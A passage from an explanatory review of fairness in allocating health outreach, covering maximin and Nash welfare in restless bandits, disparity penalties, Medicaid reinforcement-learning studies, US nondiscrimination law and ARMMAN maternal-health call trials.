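| Artificial | 20 of 100 | 20 times lower under maximin, 10 times lower under corrected Nash welfare | Almost unchanged |
| Maternal health | 60 of 200 | 2 to 4 times lower | At most 15% lower |
| Diabetes, reward fully or half based on blood sugar | 75 of 300 | 1.5 to 2.5 times lower under maximin | Virtually unchanged |

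Percentage drops in total reward understate how much benefit is lost, because the total includes people who would do well without help. In the three-group example, the number of engaged patients falls by only 11%, from 19 to 17, but the calls add two patients instead of four.

Maximin did much worse in the artificial test when it could help 33 people per round. By a rough calculation from the simulation's probabilities, helping about 17 people per round is enough to bring the three responsive groups up to 40%. The two unresponsive groups are then the worst-off, so maximin gives them the rest of the help, which doesn't benefit them. Corrected Nash welfare kept helping the responsive groups and still balanced outcomes among them. The uncorrected version gave far too much help to the smallest group, which had five members.

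The same waste would occur in the three-group example if C's patients had a 0.1 chance of being engaged with or without a call. Water-filling would give C all ten calls, and eight patients would engage, the same number as with no calls. Nash welfare would still give four calls to A and six to B, and 10.8 patients would engage. A variant called lexicographic maximin moves on to the next-lowest group when nothing can raise the lowest. It would give B all ten calls, and ten patients would engage. But if calls helped C even slightly, it would waste calls on C as water-filling does.

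### The diabetes programme

The diabetes simulation is the most detailed of the three. Each patient is responding to the care team, using the app without responding, or gone for good. Patients also have a healthy or unhealthy level of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. The model remembers whether a patient responded in earlier months, because a response takes three months to affect the test. The reward is

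α × (1 if still in the programme) + (1 − α) × (1 if HbA1c is below 8)

where α sets how much the programme values keeping patients compared with improving their blood sugar. The six groups combine two sexes with three age bands, and the age bands differ considerably:

| Age | Chance of responding when contacted | Monthly dropout without contact | Monthly chance of reaching a healthy level, without and with a response |
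|---|---|---|---|
| 30–44 | 56% | 12% | 7% and 9% |
| 45–54 | 78% | 9% | 7% and 11% |
| 55–64 | 91% | 8% | 8% and 14% |

Killian and colleagues had no data on how responding to a contact affects patients of different ages, so they assumed that it raises the chance of a healthy result by 25%, 50% and 75%, from the youngest age band to the oldest. Older patients are also more likely to respond. Together, these differences mean that one contact adds about five times as much to the chance of a healthy result for the oldest patients as for the youngest, so a policy that maximises total benefit is likely to neglect the young. Much of the inequality that the equitable policies reduce therefore comes from the assumed gains.

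Killian, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes*, ran this model for 18 months, with patients joining gradually, and recorded their health after a year. To represent current practice, they simulated contacting patients with high HbA1c at random or in order of waiting time. This raised the number with healthy levels by roughly 5% compared with no contact. The benefit-maximising, maximin and Nash policies could all double that improvement because they also considered who was likely to drop out. Maximin reduced inequality by nearly a factor of four, but slightly fewer patients reached a healthy level than under the benefit-maximising policy.

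The researchers then changed one group's probabilities so that contact barely helped. Maximin concentrated on this group at the expense of all the others. Nash welfare achieved the same total benefit as the benefit-maximising policy and produced the most equal outcomes of any policy except maximin.

They also measured how much extra staff time fairness would take. To get 200 of 300 patients to a healthy level, the programme would need about 30 contacts a month under either the benefit-maximising or the Nash policy, 45 under maximin, and up to 100 under current practice. Maximin therefore needs 50% more contacts than the benefit-maximising policy, even though its loss looked slight when they counted patients. A manager who has to hire staff would probably find the comparison of contacts more useful. But either equitable policy would still need less than half the contacts of current practice,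 at least in the simulation. The model leaves out other illnesses, which are common in people with diabetes, and nobody has yet tested the policies on real patients.

### Learning while pursuing fairness

All of these simulations assume that the transition probabilities are known. When a programme has to estimate them, the welfare function determines which errors matter. Maximising benefit requires estimates of how much a call helps each group. Maximin depends mainly on knowing which group is doing worst, and this is easier to learn from ordinary records. In this respect, it resembles targeting by need. Nash welfare requires estimates of both how well each group is doing and how much a call helps it.

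Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, combine the estimation with the division of the budget. Their version of decision-focused learning also judges decisions by whether they prevent disparities between groups, so the training accounts for how predictions affect each group's budget. They report that this "greatly improves equity with little sacrifice in utility" on both artificial and real data. The approach makes sense because errors on a small group have little effect on average accuracy, so a model trained only for that can predict poorly for the group. However, the approach cannot make up for a lack of calls in the records.

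Pardeshi and colleagues study a programme that learns as it runs, such as one that repeatedly allocates community health workers' visits among the same patients. Like Fair-UCRL, their algorithm uses optimistic estimates, but of how much each person benefits from support. In every round, it calculates the chances of support that would maximise welfare if these estimates were right, then selects people at random using those chances. They prove that the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, both for maximin and for the sum. Strict priority for the worst-off therefore doesn't make learning much slower here.

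Pardeshi and colleagues' model assumes that people who get no support have an outcome of zero, which is wrong for most health programmes and changes what the welfare functions recommend. Under this assumption, maximin equalises expected gains. A call helps a B patient half as much as an A patient, so the B patient would get twice the chance of a call. Nash welfare with equal weights gives everyone the same chance, however much they would gain. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that the model could include the outcomes people would have without support, and a programme like the three-group example would need that extension.

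Strict priority for the worst-off is much harder to learn when each decision affects a different person. Suppose a trial gives each new patient one of ten treatments, only one of which works, with a 0.5 chance of success. Nobody knows at first which one works, so the first patient's expected outcome is 0.05. The trial's score under maximin is the expected outcome of its worst-off patient, so it cannot exceed 0.05, even if the next 10,000 patients all get the right treatment.

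Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, call this "no free fairness". Their algorithm tries all treatments equally often until one is clearly beneficial, then uses an ordinary learning rule. Its guarantee weakens as p falls and becomes meaningless in the limit of maximin. Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra cost once p is below −1. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, the number of patients needed to reach a given average shortfall is proportional to

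- k, the number of treatments, when p is between −1 and 1
- k^|p| when p is below −1

With ten treatments, p = −2 would therefore need about ten times as many patients as Nash welfare, and p = −3 about a hundred times as many. The paper's algorithm nearly achieves this limit. It first finds one treatment that is almost certainly beneficial, then pairs every risky trial of another treatment with a use of the safe one, so that no patient's expected outcome falls too low.

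Nash welfare is thus about as easy to learn as the plain average, and it still gives early patients some protection. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) also gives an algorithm with optimal guarantees for it, but lists the case of several people with their own rewards as an open problem. A weekly phone programme falls between these models, because most participants return each week but some are new.

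### Who defines the groups

Maximin and Nash welfare protect only the groups that somebody has defined. Suppose the three-group programme sorts patients by language, and everyone in A and B speaks the same language. A and B then count as one group with an average of 0.35, and C as another with 0.8. Maximin gives all ten calls to the combined group, and the inner step ranks its members by benefit, so all ten go to A. B gets nothing, as under the benefit-maximising policy, even though the programme now aims to put the worst-off group first.

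Splitting a group can affect the allocation just as much. If the programme divides A into two groups of five, A's outcome enters the product twice. The uncorrected Nash algorithm then gives A nine calls and B one, instead of four and six, although no patient's circumstances have changed. The size correction largely prevents this, giving A about 3.3 calls and B about 6.7.

Killian and colleagues chose age and sex because they had data on them, and suggest adding race, ethnicity or location where programmes record them. Their method puts each person in only one group, so adding a characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Splitting each of the six diabetes groups into four income brackets would make 24 groups, with only 12 or 13 of the 300 patients in each. Estimates for such small groups would be very noisy, and a group might look worst-off only because of chance variation in its records.

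### What happens within a group

A group average can also hide the fact that some people never get help. Under Nash welfare, six of B's ten patients get a call each week. If the same six are always called, they each have a 0.4 chance of being engaged and the other four stay at 0.2. If the calls rotate, each patient averages 0.32. The group average is 0.32 in both cases, so the welfare function gives both policies the same score.

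Rotating support among patients does not reduce the total benefit if the patients really are alike. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) apply generalised Gini welfare to individuals instead of groups. They prove that when everyone has the same probabilities and rewards, a policy that maximises the total reward and treats people interchangeably is also the fairest by this measure, however much extra weight the worst-off get. The programme can keep using the Whittle index within such a group, as long as it breaks ties at random.

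People in a real group differ, and the inner step still maximises benefit. In another of the earlier variants, two of B's patients would gain 0.7 from a call and the other eight only 0.075. If the programme can tell them apart and maximises Nash welfare, it calls those two every week and gives the remaining eight calls to A. B's average rises from 0.2 to 0.34, but eight of its patients never get a call. The benefit-maximising policy would produce the same list. Under maximin, all of B's patients get calls and none of A's do, although A's patients would gain more than most of B's. To rule out starvation under either function, a programme would have to guarantee each person a minimum chance of a call.

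Chance raises a similar problem. Suppose the programme flips a coin once a year and gives all of that year's calls to either A or B. Before the flip, A's expected average is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, the same as if it flipped the coin every week. But the yearly flip leaves one group with no calls all year. Kim and colleagues distinguish between two ways of applying the welfare function. One applies it to expected outcomes, which treats these two policies as equal. The other applies it to each possible course of events and then averages the results. They consider the second more suitable when the result of a single run matters most, as it often would to a patient.

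### Choosing a welfare function

Kim and colleagues' algorithm produces a small set of policies such that, for every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one of them comes close to the best possible score. Managers therefore don't have to choose p in advance. The researchers tested the algorithm on ARMMAN data, using a fixed collection of ready-made policies. A single well-chosen policy achieved at least 92% of the best score for every p, and two policies achieved 98%. A policy picked at random averaged 48%.

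The choice still matters, because a high score can hide large differences between groups. In the three-group example, maximin's allocation achieves at least 89% of the best score for every p, yet it takes all ten calls away from A. The method is more useful as a way for managers to compare a few policies by their effects on each group. In one of the ARMMAN examples, three policies affected age and education groups quite differently.

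Participants could also share in the decision directly. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that fairness includes having a say in decisions, which outcome-based objectives such as Nash welfare and maximin can deny people. In their model, each of N people controls 1/N of the probability of choosing an option and must assign it all to their favourite. They prove that equal say and outcome-based fairness can require different policies, so someone still has to choose between them. In their experiments, giving people an equal say reduced total welfare and equality only slightly.

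Suppose each of the 30 patients could choose whether all the calls went to A or to B, and wanted whichever helped them more. A's ten patients would choose A, B's ten would choose B, and C's would have no preference. Caiata and colleagues' rule would flip a fair coin each week to choose between them. On average, 18 patients would engage and B's average would be 0.30, compared with 17.8 and 0.32 under Nash welfare. The results are close only because A and B have the same number of patients. If A had 30 patients and B ten, A would get the calls three times as often as B.

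## Penalties for disparity and limits on harm

Maximin and Nash welfare replace the total reward with a different objective. A programme can also keep the total and subtract a penalty for inequality, so that the aim becomes to

maximise total reward − λ × disparity

The disparity can be any measure of unfairness, such as the gap between two groups' outcomes or between their chances of receiving a call. The weight λ is the amount of reward the programme would give up to reduce the disparity by one unit.

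A *hard constraint* sets a limit, ε, instead:

maximise total reward, subject to disparity ≤ ε

Algorithms usually solve this version by replacing the limit with a penalty on disparity, much as Whittle did with the weekly budget of calls. The penalty per unit of disparity is again λ, and it measures how much reward the programme would gain, per unit of disparity, if the limit were relaxed slightly.

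### Linear and squared penalties in the three-group example

Suppose the disparity is the gap between the average outcomes of A and B. If A gets x of the ten calls and B gets the rest, then

patients engaged = 17 + 0.2x

gap = 0.1 + 0.06x

Moving one call from A to B reduces the number of engaged patients by 0.2 and narrows the gap by 0.06. With a linear penalty, the move is worthwhile if 0.06λ is more than 0.2, which requires λ to be above about 3.3. Every call has the same effect here, so if moving one is worthwhile, so is moving all ten. A gets every call when λ is 3.3, but B gets every call when λ is 3.4.

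A squared penalty, λ × gap², rises faster when the gap is wide than when it is narrow, so calls move gradually. With λ = 5, the best value of x is 3.9, which gives A about four calls and B about six, the same split as under Nash welfare, and 17.8 patients engage.

| λ | Calls to A and B, linear penalty | Calls to A and B, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| 3 | 10, 0 | 8, 2 |
| 5 | 0, 10 | 4, 6 |
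| 10 | 0, 10 | 1, 9 |
| 20 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

The same λ penalizes a given gap differently in the two columns, because it multiplies the gap in one and the square of the gap in the other. In a real population, where gains vary from person to person, a linear penalty would also shift calls more gradually.

A hard limit of 0.4 on the gap gives A and B five calls each, and 18 patients engage. The limit's Lagrange multiplier is 3.3, but a linear penalty with λ = 3.3 would not reliably produce the same split, because every split scores the same at that value. A limit therefore suits a programme that knows how large a gap it will accept, but the limit may be impossible to meet. No allocation of calls can bring the gap below 0.1, because A's patients average 0.5 without any calls and B's cannot average more than 0.4.

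The result also depends on what the penalty measures. If it measures the gap in the chance of a call, a linear penalty with any λ above 1 gives A and B five calls each. Raising λ further doesn't move more calls to B, because that would open a gap in the other direction.

### Levelling down

A gap can also narrow because the better-off group does worse, which philosophers call *levelling down*. When a linear penalty moves all ten calls to B, the gap narrows by 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from A's losses and 0.2 from B's gains.

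Now suppose B's patients speak a language that none of the available health workers speak, so calling them has no effect. A limit of 0.4 on the gap then allows A only two calls a week. The other eight calls help nobody, and 15.8 patients engage instead of 19. A linear penalty with λ above 10 is worse, because it takes every call away from A and only 15 patients engage.

One safeguard is to penalise a group's shortfall instead of the gap:

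penalty = λ × (target − B's outcome), or 0 if B has reached the target

Making A worse off does not reduce this penalty. If calls to B have no effect, the penalty is the same under every policy, and A keeps its calls.

Designers can also require that no group do worse than it does now. Suppose the programme currently uses the lottery among all 30 patients. Giving B the calls that now go to C would raise B's average from 0.27 to 0.33 without affecting A or C, and 17.7 patients would engage instead of 17. But if the programme started from the benefit-maximising policy, this rule would block any change, because every call for B would have to come from A. The rule makes sense when the existing policy is wasteful, but it preserves inequality when that policy is efficient and unequal.

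### Weighing outcomes against spending

In *Learning to Be Fair* (2021), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues applied a linear penalty to the problem of how a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, might choose which clients' rides to court to pay for. Clients who miss a hearing can be jailed. The same choice arises with rides to medical appointments.

The policy that gets the most people to court offers rides to the clients whose chance of attending rises most per dollar. This favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. The researchers used records of 22,283 cases and assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone given a ride attends. With a budget of $80,000, the policy would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

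They therefore subtract a penalty for unequal spending:

utility = average value of the outcomes − sum over groups of λ × |average spending on the group − average spending on everyone|

A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each kind of person and each kind of help. The outcomes, the spending and the budget are weighted sums of these probabilities. The absolute values of the gaps are not, but the algorithm can replace each with a new variable that must be at least as large as the gap in either direction. The problem is then a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. With 1,000 kinds of people, ten groups and five kinds of help, solving it took one to two seconds. A squared penalty is harder to compute.

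When there is only one kind of help to offer, the best policy ranks the people in each group by how much they would gain per dollar and helps those above a threshold, which can differ between groups.

The researchers surveyed 136 Americans about their preferences for an invented place where Black residents live farther from the courthouse than white residents. Most were willing to accept some missed hearings in return for more rides for Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both favoured giving Black clients about half of the rides on average, but views varied widely within each party. A single λ would hide that disagreement, as the average weights did in the smoking-cessation study.

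The method can also learn while it allocates. After each client, the algorithm updates its estimates of how much help raises attendance, solves the linear program again and uses the new policy for the next client. In 2,000 simulations of 1,000 clients each, the researchers compared a randomised trial with Thompson sampling and UCB, a method that relies on optimistic estimates. Thompson sampling and UCB both learned better policies than the trial and achieved more while learning them.

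The simulations used a λ of 0.004, so a $1 difference between a group's spending per client and the $5 average counted as much as 0.4 missed hearings per 100 clients.

| Learning method | Spending per Vietnamese client relative to the average, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | −$3.36 | −$2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | −$2.19 | −$1.21 |
| Mostly the best-looking policy, with occasional random choices | −$2.38 | −$1.29 |

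The penalty narrowed the gap by about a dollar. Under UCB, the programme still spent only $2.79 per Vietnamese client, so a mild penalty can leave a large disparity.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also found that the penalty does not change their estimates of how much trial data a programme needs. Spending can be calculated from the policy and the known costs, so the algorithm has nothing extra to learn. A penalty on outcomes, like the one on the gap between A and B, lacks this advantage because the programme has to estimate each group's outcomes.

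### When people don't take up what is offered

A ride or a call helps only if the person uses it. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, splits the gain from an offer into two parts:

gain from an offer = (increase in the chance of taking it up) × (benefit of taking it up)

This assumes that an offer has no effect on people who would have done the same without it.

In the three-group example, suppose answering a call raises anyone's chance of being engaged by 0.5, but 80% of A's patients answer and only 40% of B's. The average gain per call is still 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, although a conversation helps both groups equally. Five calls to each group would lead to four conversations in A and two in B, so Zhou applies the penalty to the gap in take-up. Equalising conversations would take about 3.3 calls to A and 6.7 to B, and 17.7 patients would engage.

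Changing how the programme calls B could work much better. If evening calls raised B's answer rate to 80%, five calls each would produce equal numbers of conversations and 19 engaged patients. The programme would then be fair without engaging fewer patients, which no choice of λ could achieve.

Zhou found a similar pattern in a San Francisco trial of text reminders for people receiving food assistance, who must complete an interview every year to keep it. Among the people whom a benefit-maximising policy would remind, white and non-white recipients gained about equally from completing the interview, but the reminder had less effect on whether non-white recipients completed it. A language barrier is one possible reason. Penalising the gap would send more reminders to people who tend not to act on them, so Zhou recommends finding the cause of a disparity before choosing a remedy. Here the remedy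 is probably more help with the interview itself.

If a programme does limit the gap in take-up and has no other budget, the best rule adjusts each person's benefit from taking up the offer by

λ ÷ (group's share of the population)

It subtracts this amount for the group with higher take-up and adds it for the other. It then makes an offer when the result is positive and the offer would raise take-up. If the programme cannot use group membership, it uses the average adjustment among people with the same other characteristics.

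A policy that meets a limit in past data can exceed it with new people, because the estimates are noisy. This happened often in Zhou's simulations, and setting a stricter limit when estimates were noisier improved compliance.

Zhou's method can also cap how much total benefit may fall relative to an existing policy. This prevents closing a gap through a very large loss in total benefit, though one group may still lose. In a second case study, on electronic monitoring of defendants awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois, the existing rule left a lot of room for improvement. Monitoring is a burden, so the concern was that some groups are monitored too much. Redesigning the scorecard that recommends monitoring cut the worst-case disparity from 5.7 to 2.5 percentage points, even without a fairness penalty.

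### Separate harm thresholds for each group

A policy penalized for disparity can still recommend risky actions. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate limit on risk for each group. The researchers work at Waymark, a company that manages care for people on Medicaid, and used its records. Waymark's care teams choose among nine kinds of action, including phone calls, home visits and no contact. The reward is negative after an adverse event, such as an emergency, and zero otherwise.

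Their method, FG-FARL, works offline in three steps:

1. A model estimates the risk of an adverse event from each record of a member's state.
2. For each group, the method sets a threshold and counts the records below it as safe.
3. It trains a policy on the safe records from all groups.

It can set the thresholds in two ways:

- **Equal coverage:** the threshold is the risk that a share α of the group's records exceed. With α = 0.1, the safest 90% of each group's records count as safe.
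- **Capped harm:** the threshold is as high as possible while the rate of adverse events among the group's safe records stays at or below h + ε. Here h is the rate among all safe records when everyone has the same threshold, and ε is a tolerance.

Suppose there are 1,000 records from older members and 1,000 from younger members, and a single threshold excludes the riskiest 200 overall. If 160 of those belong to older members, coverage is 84% for them and 96% for younger members. Excluding 100 records from each group would equalise coverage. However, older members' records classed as safe would then include more adverse events, so equalising coverage can make harm less equal.

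"Coverage" here means the share of a group's records that the policy learns from, not the share of people who get help, which the method does not equalise. An adverse event in the records may have been unrelated to the care team's action.

Basu and colleagues compared FG-FARL with three other methods, and the differences in estimated value were not meaningful. Behaviour cloning imitates all past decisions, HACO uses a single threshold for everyone, and Fair-BC gives groups with fewer safe records more weight in training. Values closer to zero mean fewer adverse events. With equal coverage across age groups, the estimates were −0.165941 for both FG-FARL and HACO, −0.165938 for behaviour cloning and −0.166113 for Fair-BC. An estimate that also reweights the records gave −0.157 for FG-FARL, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.171 to −0.144, and −0.158 for Fair-BC.

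The fairness results depended on how the method set the thresholds. Each range in the table runs from the lowest group's value to the highest group's value.

| Thresholds | Records counted as safe | Adverse events among them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage by age | 87.7% to 88.0% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| Equal coverage by race | 87.5% to 88.1% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| Equal coverage by sex | 87.8% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
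| Capped harm by race | 99.6% to 99.7% | 1.6% to 1.8% |
| Capped harm by sex | 99.6% to 99.7% | 1.7% |

The equal-coverage thresholds worked as intended, but the harm cap had almost no effect. The tolerance was 2 percentage points, which put the cap at about 3.1%, while the rate of adverse events was below 2% in nearly all the records. Changing α from 0.05 to 0.2 had no visible effect for the same reason.

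Basu and colleagues attribute the nearly identical values to rare adverse events and a deliberately simple evaluation method. Another reason is that the policies hardly differ. In its last step, FG-FARL learns to imitate what staff did in safe states, much as behaviour cloning does in all states. The largest weight it learned was only 0.004, so a typical difference in age or timing changes the odds of an action by less than half a percent, and the policy recommends nearly the same mix of actions to everyone.

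Outcomes also remained unequal between racial groups. The estimated value was −0.123 for Black members, −0.127 for White members and −0.199 for Hispanic members. All three values were the same to three decimal places under Fair-BC. The study is good evidence that separate thresholds can equalise coverage, but it gives no reason to expect better or more equal health.

Coverage is also harder to guarantee for small groups. A group needs at least 200 records to have its own threshold, and smaller groups share the general one. With 200 records and a 90% target, the researchers' formula guarantees only about 80% coverage, at 95% confidence.

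Once the policy is running, a programme can also use the thresholds to stop the software from making recommendations for anyone above them. Staff would then have to decide about the highest-risk members without its help. That may be the safest option, but a programme should check that these members still get support, since they may need it most.

### The Medicaid study of acute care events

*Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) also uses Waymark's records and reports a much larger effect. The study covered 3,175 people in care management in Virginia and Washington in 2023 and 2024. Its algorithm chooses the next kind of help from nine options, including watchful waiting and support with chronic conditions, mental health, substance use, and food or housing.

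The algorithm, SARSA, is a relative of Q-learning. After each step in the records, it updates its estimate for the action taken:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + β × estimate for the next action taken − old estimate)

Basu and colleagues chose SARSA, which learns from the next action that staff actually took, because they expected it to stay closer to established practice than Q-learning, which uses the best available next action. The reward penalises emergency visits and hospital stays and gives credit for lowering a patient's risk score, with bonuses for preventing acute events and for choosing help that matches the patient's main problem. It does not penalise differences between groups. Separate rules block actions that would be inappropriate for the patient.

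The researchers trained and tuned the algorithm on 90% of the patients and tested it on the other 318. The test was a simulation, so nobody in it received care that the algorithm had chosen. A second model had learned from the records how patients' states change after each kind of help, and it simulated what would happen to each patient under usual practice and under SARSA.

In the simulation, 58% of patients had an acute care event under usual practice and 46% under SARSA, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8). If this estimate is right, the programme would prevent one event for about every eight patients whose care followed the algorithm. The estimated benefit was largest for high-risk patients, with one event prevented for every five, compared with one for every 23 low-risk patients.

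The result depends on a model whose predicted probabilities were off by 8 percentage points on average, which is large next to a 12-point effect. Another statistical method gave a difference of 11.2 points. The researchers took this as a sign that unrecorded differences between patients were unlikely to matter much, but both methods adjust only for what the records contain. If staff gave mental health support mainly to patients who were visibly in crisis, and the records did not show the crisis, that support would look less effective than it was.

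The recommendations also differed greatly from usual practice.

| Kind of help | Usual practice | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health | 34% | 4% |
| Housing | 10% | 3% |
| Food | 9% | 1% |

Over a quarter of the recommendations were for substance use support, which staff had almost never chosen. The records therefore contain almost no evidence of how well this support works for these patients, and the simulation had to extrapolate. Clinical reviewers read 200 cases in which the algorithm's recommendation differed from the staff's choice, and thought the algorithm had often detected substance use behind symptoms of anxiety or depression. Their review makes the recommendations plausible but does not show that following them would prevent hospital visits.

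To measure fairness, the study used the *equalised odds discrepancy*:

the larger of |TPR₁ − TPR₂| and |FPR₁ − FPR₂|

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome who are correctly identified. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly identified. The subscripts stand for two groups. The discrepancy between women and men was 3.8% under SARSA and 5.3% under usual practice. Between racial and ethnic groups, it was 5.6% under SARSA and 8.9% under usual practice. Basu and colleagues considered values up to 5% acceptable, so the racial and ethnic discrepancy under SARSA was still above their limit.

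These improvements are hard to interpret. The measure comes from predicting whether someone has an outcome, and it is unclear what counts as a correct identification when an algorithm recommends one of nine kinds of help. The study's abstract describes the same percentages as disparities in acute event rates, a different quantity. The groups were also very small. If the test patients resembled the full sample, only about three were Asian and 16 were Hispanic, so one patient's outcome could change a group's rate by many percentage points.

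The researchers call for a randomised trial, which would show whether the recommendations prevent acute events. It would also show whether staff follow the recommendations and patients accept the help, as the simulation assumes. Comparing racial groups would require far more than 318 patients.

### Whether thresholds may depend on race or sex

With separate thresholds by race or sex, two people with the same predicted risk can get different treatment because of their group. The penalty in *Learning to Be Fair* has a similar effect. Ignoring group membership can also be unfair. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research in which criminal risk scores that ignored gender overestimated women's risk of reoffending, which could lead courts to detain more women.

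Opponents can point to cases where using race did harm. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to health organisations, cites an equation for kidney function that adjusts for race. It led to fewer specialist referrals and transplant list places for Black patients. A newer equation does not use race.

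The two central federal laws in the United States are Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes with federal funding. Section 1557 applies to health programmes and also covers sex, age and disability. The 2024 regulation on "patient care decision support tools" implements Section 1557.

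That regulation does not forbid tools from using race or sex. According to HHS's letter, organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools, including those that allocate resources, use a protected characteristic, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. HHS described race as "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose, so thresholds by age are probably easier to defend than thresholds by race.

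In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026). HHS said at the time that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining protections for sex.

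Enforcement of Title VI has changed more. Its regulations used to cover *disparate impact*, meaning practices that affect one group worse even if nobody intends it. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and HHS (2026) did the same in July 2026. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, reports that the HHS change took effect immediately and without public consultation. HHS is now unlikely to act under Title VI against a tool like the 2019 cost score, which ranked Black patients too low without using race. It is less clear how HHS will apply the separate Section 1557 regulation to such a tool.

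Using race to correct a gap, however, now carries a clear legal risk. In 2026, HHS concluded that Duke University's medical school had deliberately disadvantaged white and Asian applicants because its admissions process considered race and "race-revealing proxies". The complaint relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard's use of race in admissions, according to HHS's letter to the school. Allocating health support is different from admitting students, so this does not settle whether a care programme may set thresholds by race. But a federally funded programme that did so could expect a challenge.

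Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest using geography or socioeconomic status where the law rules out using race. That may not be legally safe if the real aim is to reach a racial group. The Washington Examiner's *Federally funded hospital networks face HHS complaint over race-based scholarships* describes HHS guidance that prohibits medical schools from using race-neutral criteria as a pretext for considering race.

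Measuring disparities differs from using race to decide who gets help. In July 2025, the attorney general advised federally funded organisations to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. The law firm Pillsbury considers this advice to be in tension with the later end of disparate-impact liability. A programme could therefore check its results by race and sex and respond to the specific barriers it finds. In the three-group example, it could make evening calls to anyone who does not answer during the day, which would help B's patients without using their group to decide whom to call.

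## What field trials and audits show about allocation in use

Most of the evidence on correcting unfair allocation comes from simulations and past records. But SAHELI, a project that ran in India from 2020 to 2025, provides three large randomised studies of an allocation algorithm, an audit of who got help, and a study of the health workers who used it. Researchers at Google, Harvard and elsewhere ran the project with ARMMAN, a nonprofit that runs a maternal health phone programme. The programme sends women recorded messages of one to two minutes during pregnancy and the child's first year. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and around 22% drop out within three months.

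*Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* describes the project's first approach, a model built on the call records of over 300,000 women to predict who might stop engaging. In a pilot, calls guided by these predictions raised measures of engagement by 61%. But a risk model can flag far more women than staff can call, and it doesn't show whom to call first in a given week. The researchers therefore switched to a restless bandit, which ranks women by how much a call would increase their engagement.

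The system went into regular use in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues report that it benefited more than 350,000 mothers. It probably didn't lead to a live call for most of them, because staff could make 1,000 calls a week in 2022. At that rate, it would take almost seven years to call 350,000 women once.

### A trial against calling in rotation

In April 2021, Mate and colleagues began a trial with 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups of almost equal size. All the women got the recorded messages and could ask for a call. In each of two groups, staff also made about 225 unrequested calls a week. They called the women with the highest Whittle index in one group and called women in order of enrolment in the other. The callers did not know which group a woman was in. After seven weeks, about 20% of the women in each of these two groups had received a call.

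Engagement usually declines over time, so the trial measured how much of the decline each policy prevented:

cumulative drops = sum over weeks of (number engaged at the start − number engaged that week)

A woman who stops listening and stays away for four weeks adds four drops.

| Policy | Cumulative drops | Reduction compared with no calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls from staff | 1,944 | – | – |
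| Calls in rotation | 1,843 | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Calls by Whittle index | 1,322 | 32.0% | 0.044 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the policies had the same effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The index meets that standard when compared with making no calls, but not when compared with rotation, where it had 28.3% fewer drops and a p-value of 0.098. The evidence that calls chosen by the index help is therefore stronger than the evidence that the index chooses better than simple rotation.

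In the first week, all of the index's calls went to women who were not engaged, from only four of the 40 clusters. Rotation reached 20 clusters, and 64% of its calls went to women who were not engaged. The index's list widened to seven clusters in the second week but was still concentrated, a pattern that can lead to starvation.

Of the non-engaged women whom staff called in the first week, 31.2% were engaged by week seven under the index and 13.7% under rotation. These percentages don't show how much the calls helped, because the index may have picked women who were more likely to return anyway. The totals for whole groups do not have this problem.

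### A trial of two learning methods

A later trial compared two ways of learning whom to call, using three groups of 3,000 women. One group got no calls from staff. In the other two, staff made 300 calls a week for six weeks. They chose whom to call with the two-step method of predicting and then optimising in one group, and with decision-focused learning in the other. Compared with the group without calls, which had 1,765 drops, decision-focused learning prevented 560 drops (31%) and the two-step method prevented 181 (10%).

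The two-step method prevented 32% of engagement drops in 2021 but only 10% here. The percentages have different bases, because women without calls lost an average of 0.25 engaged weeks in the first trial and 0.59 in the second. But the method also prevented fewer drops per call, about 0.1 instead of 0.4. Some of that decline is expected, because the second trial called 60% of the women in each group and so reached much further down the list.

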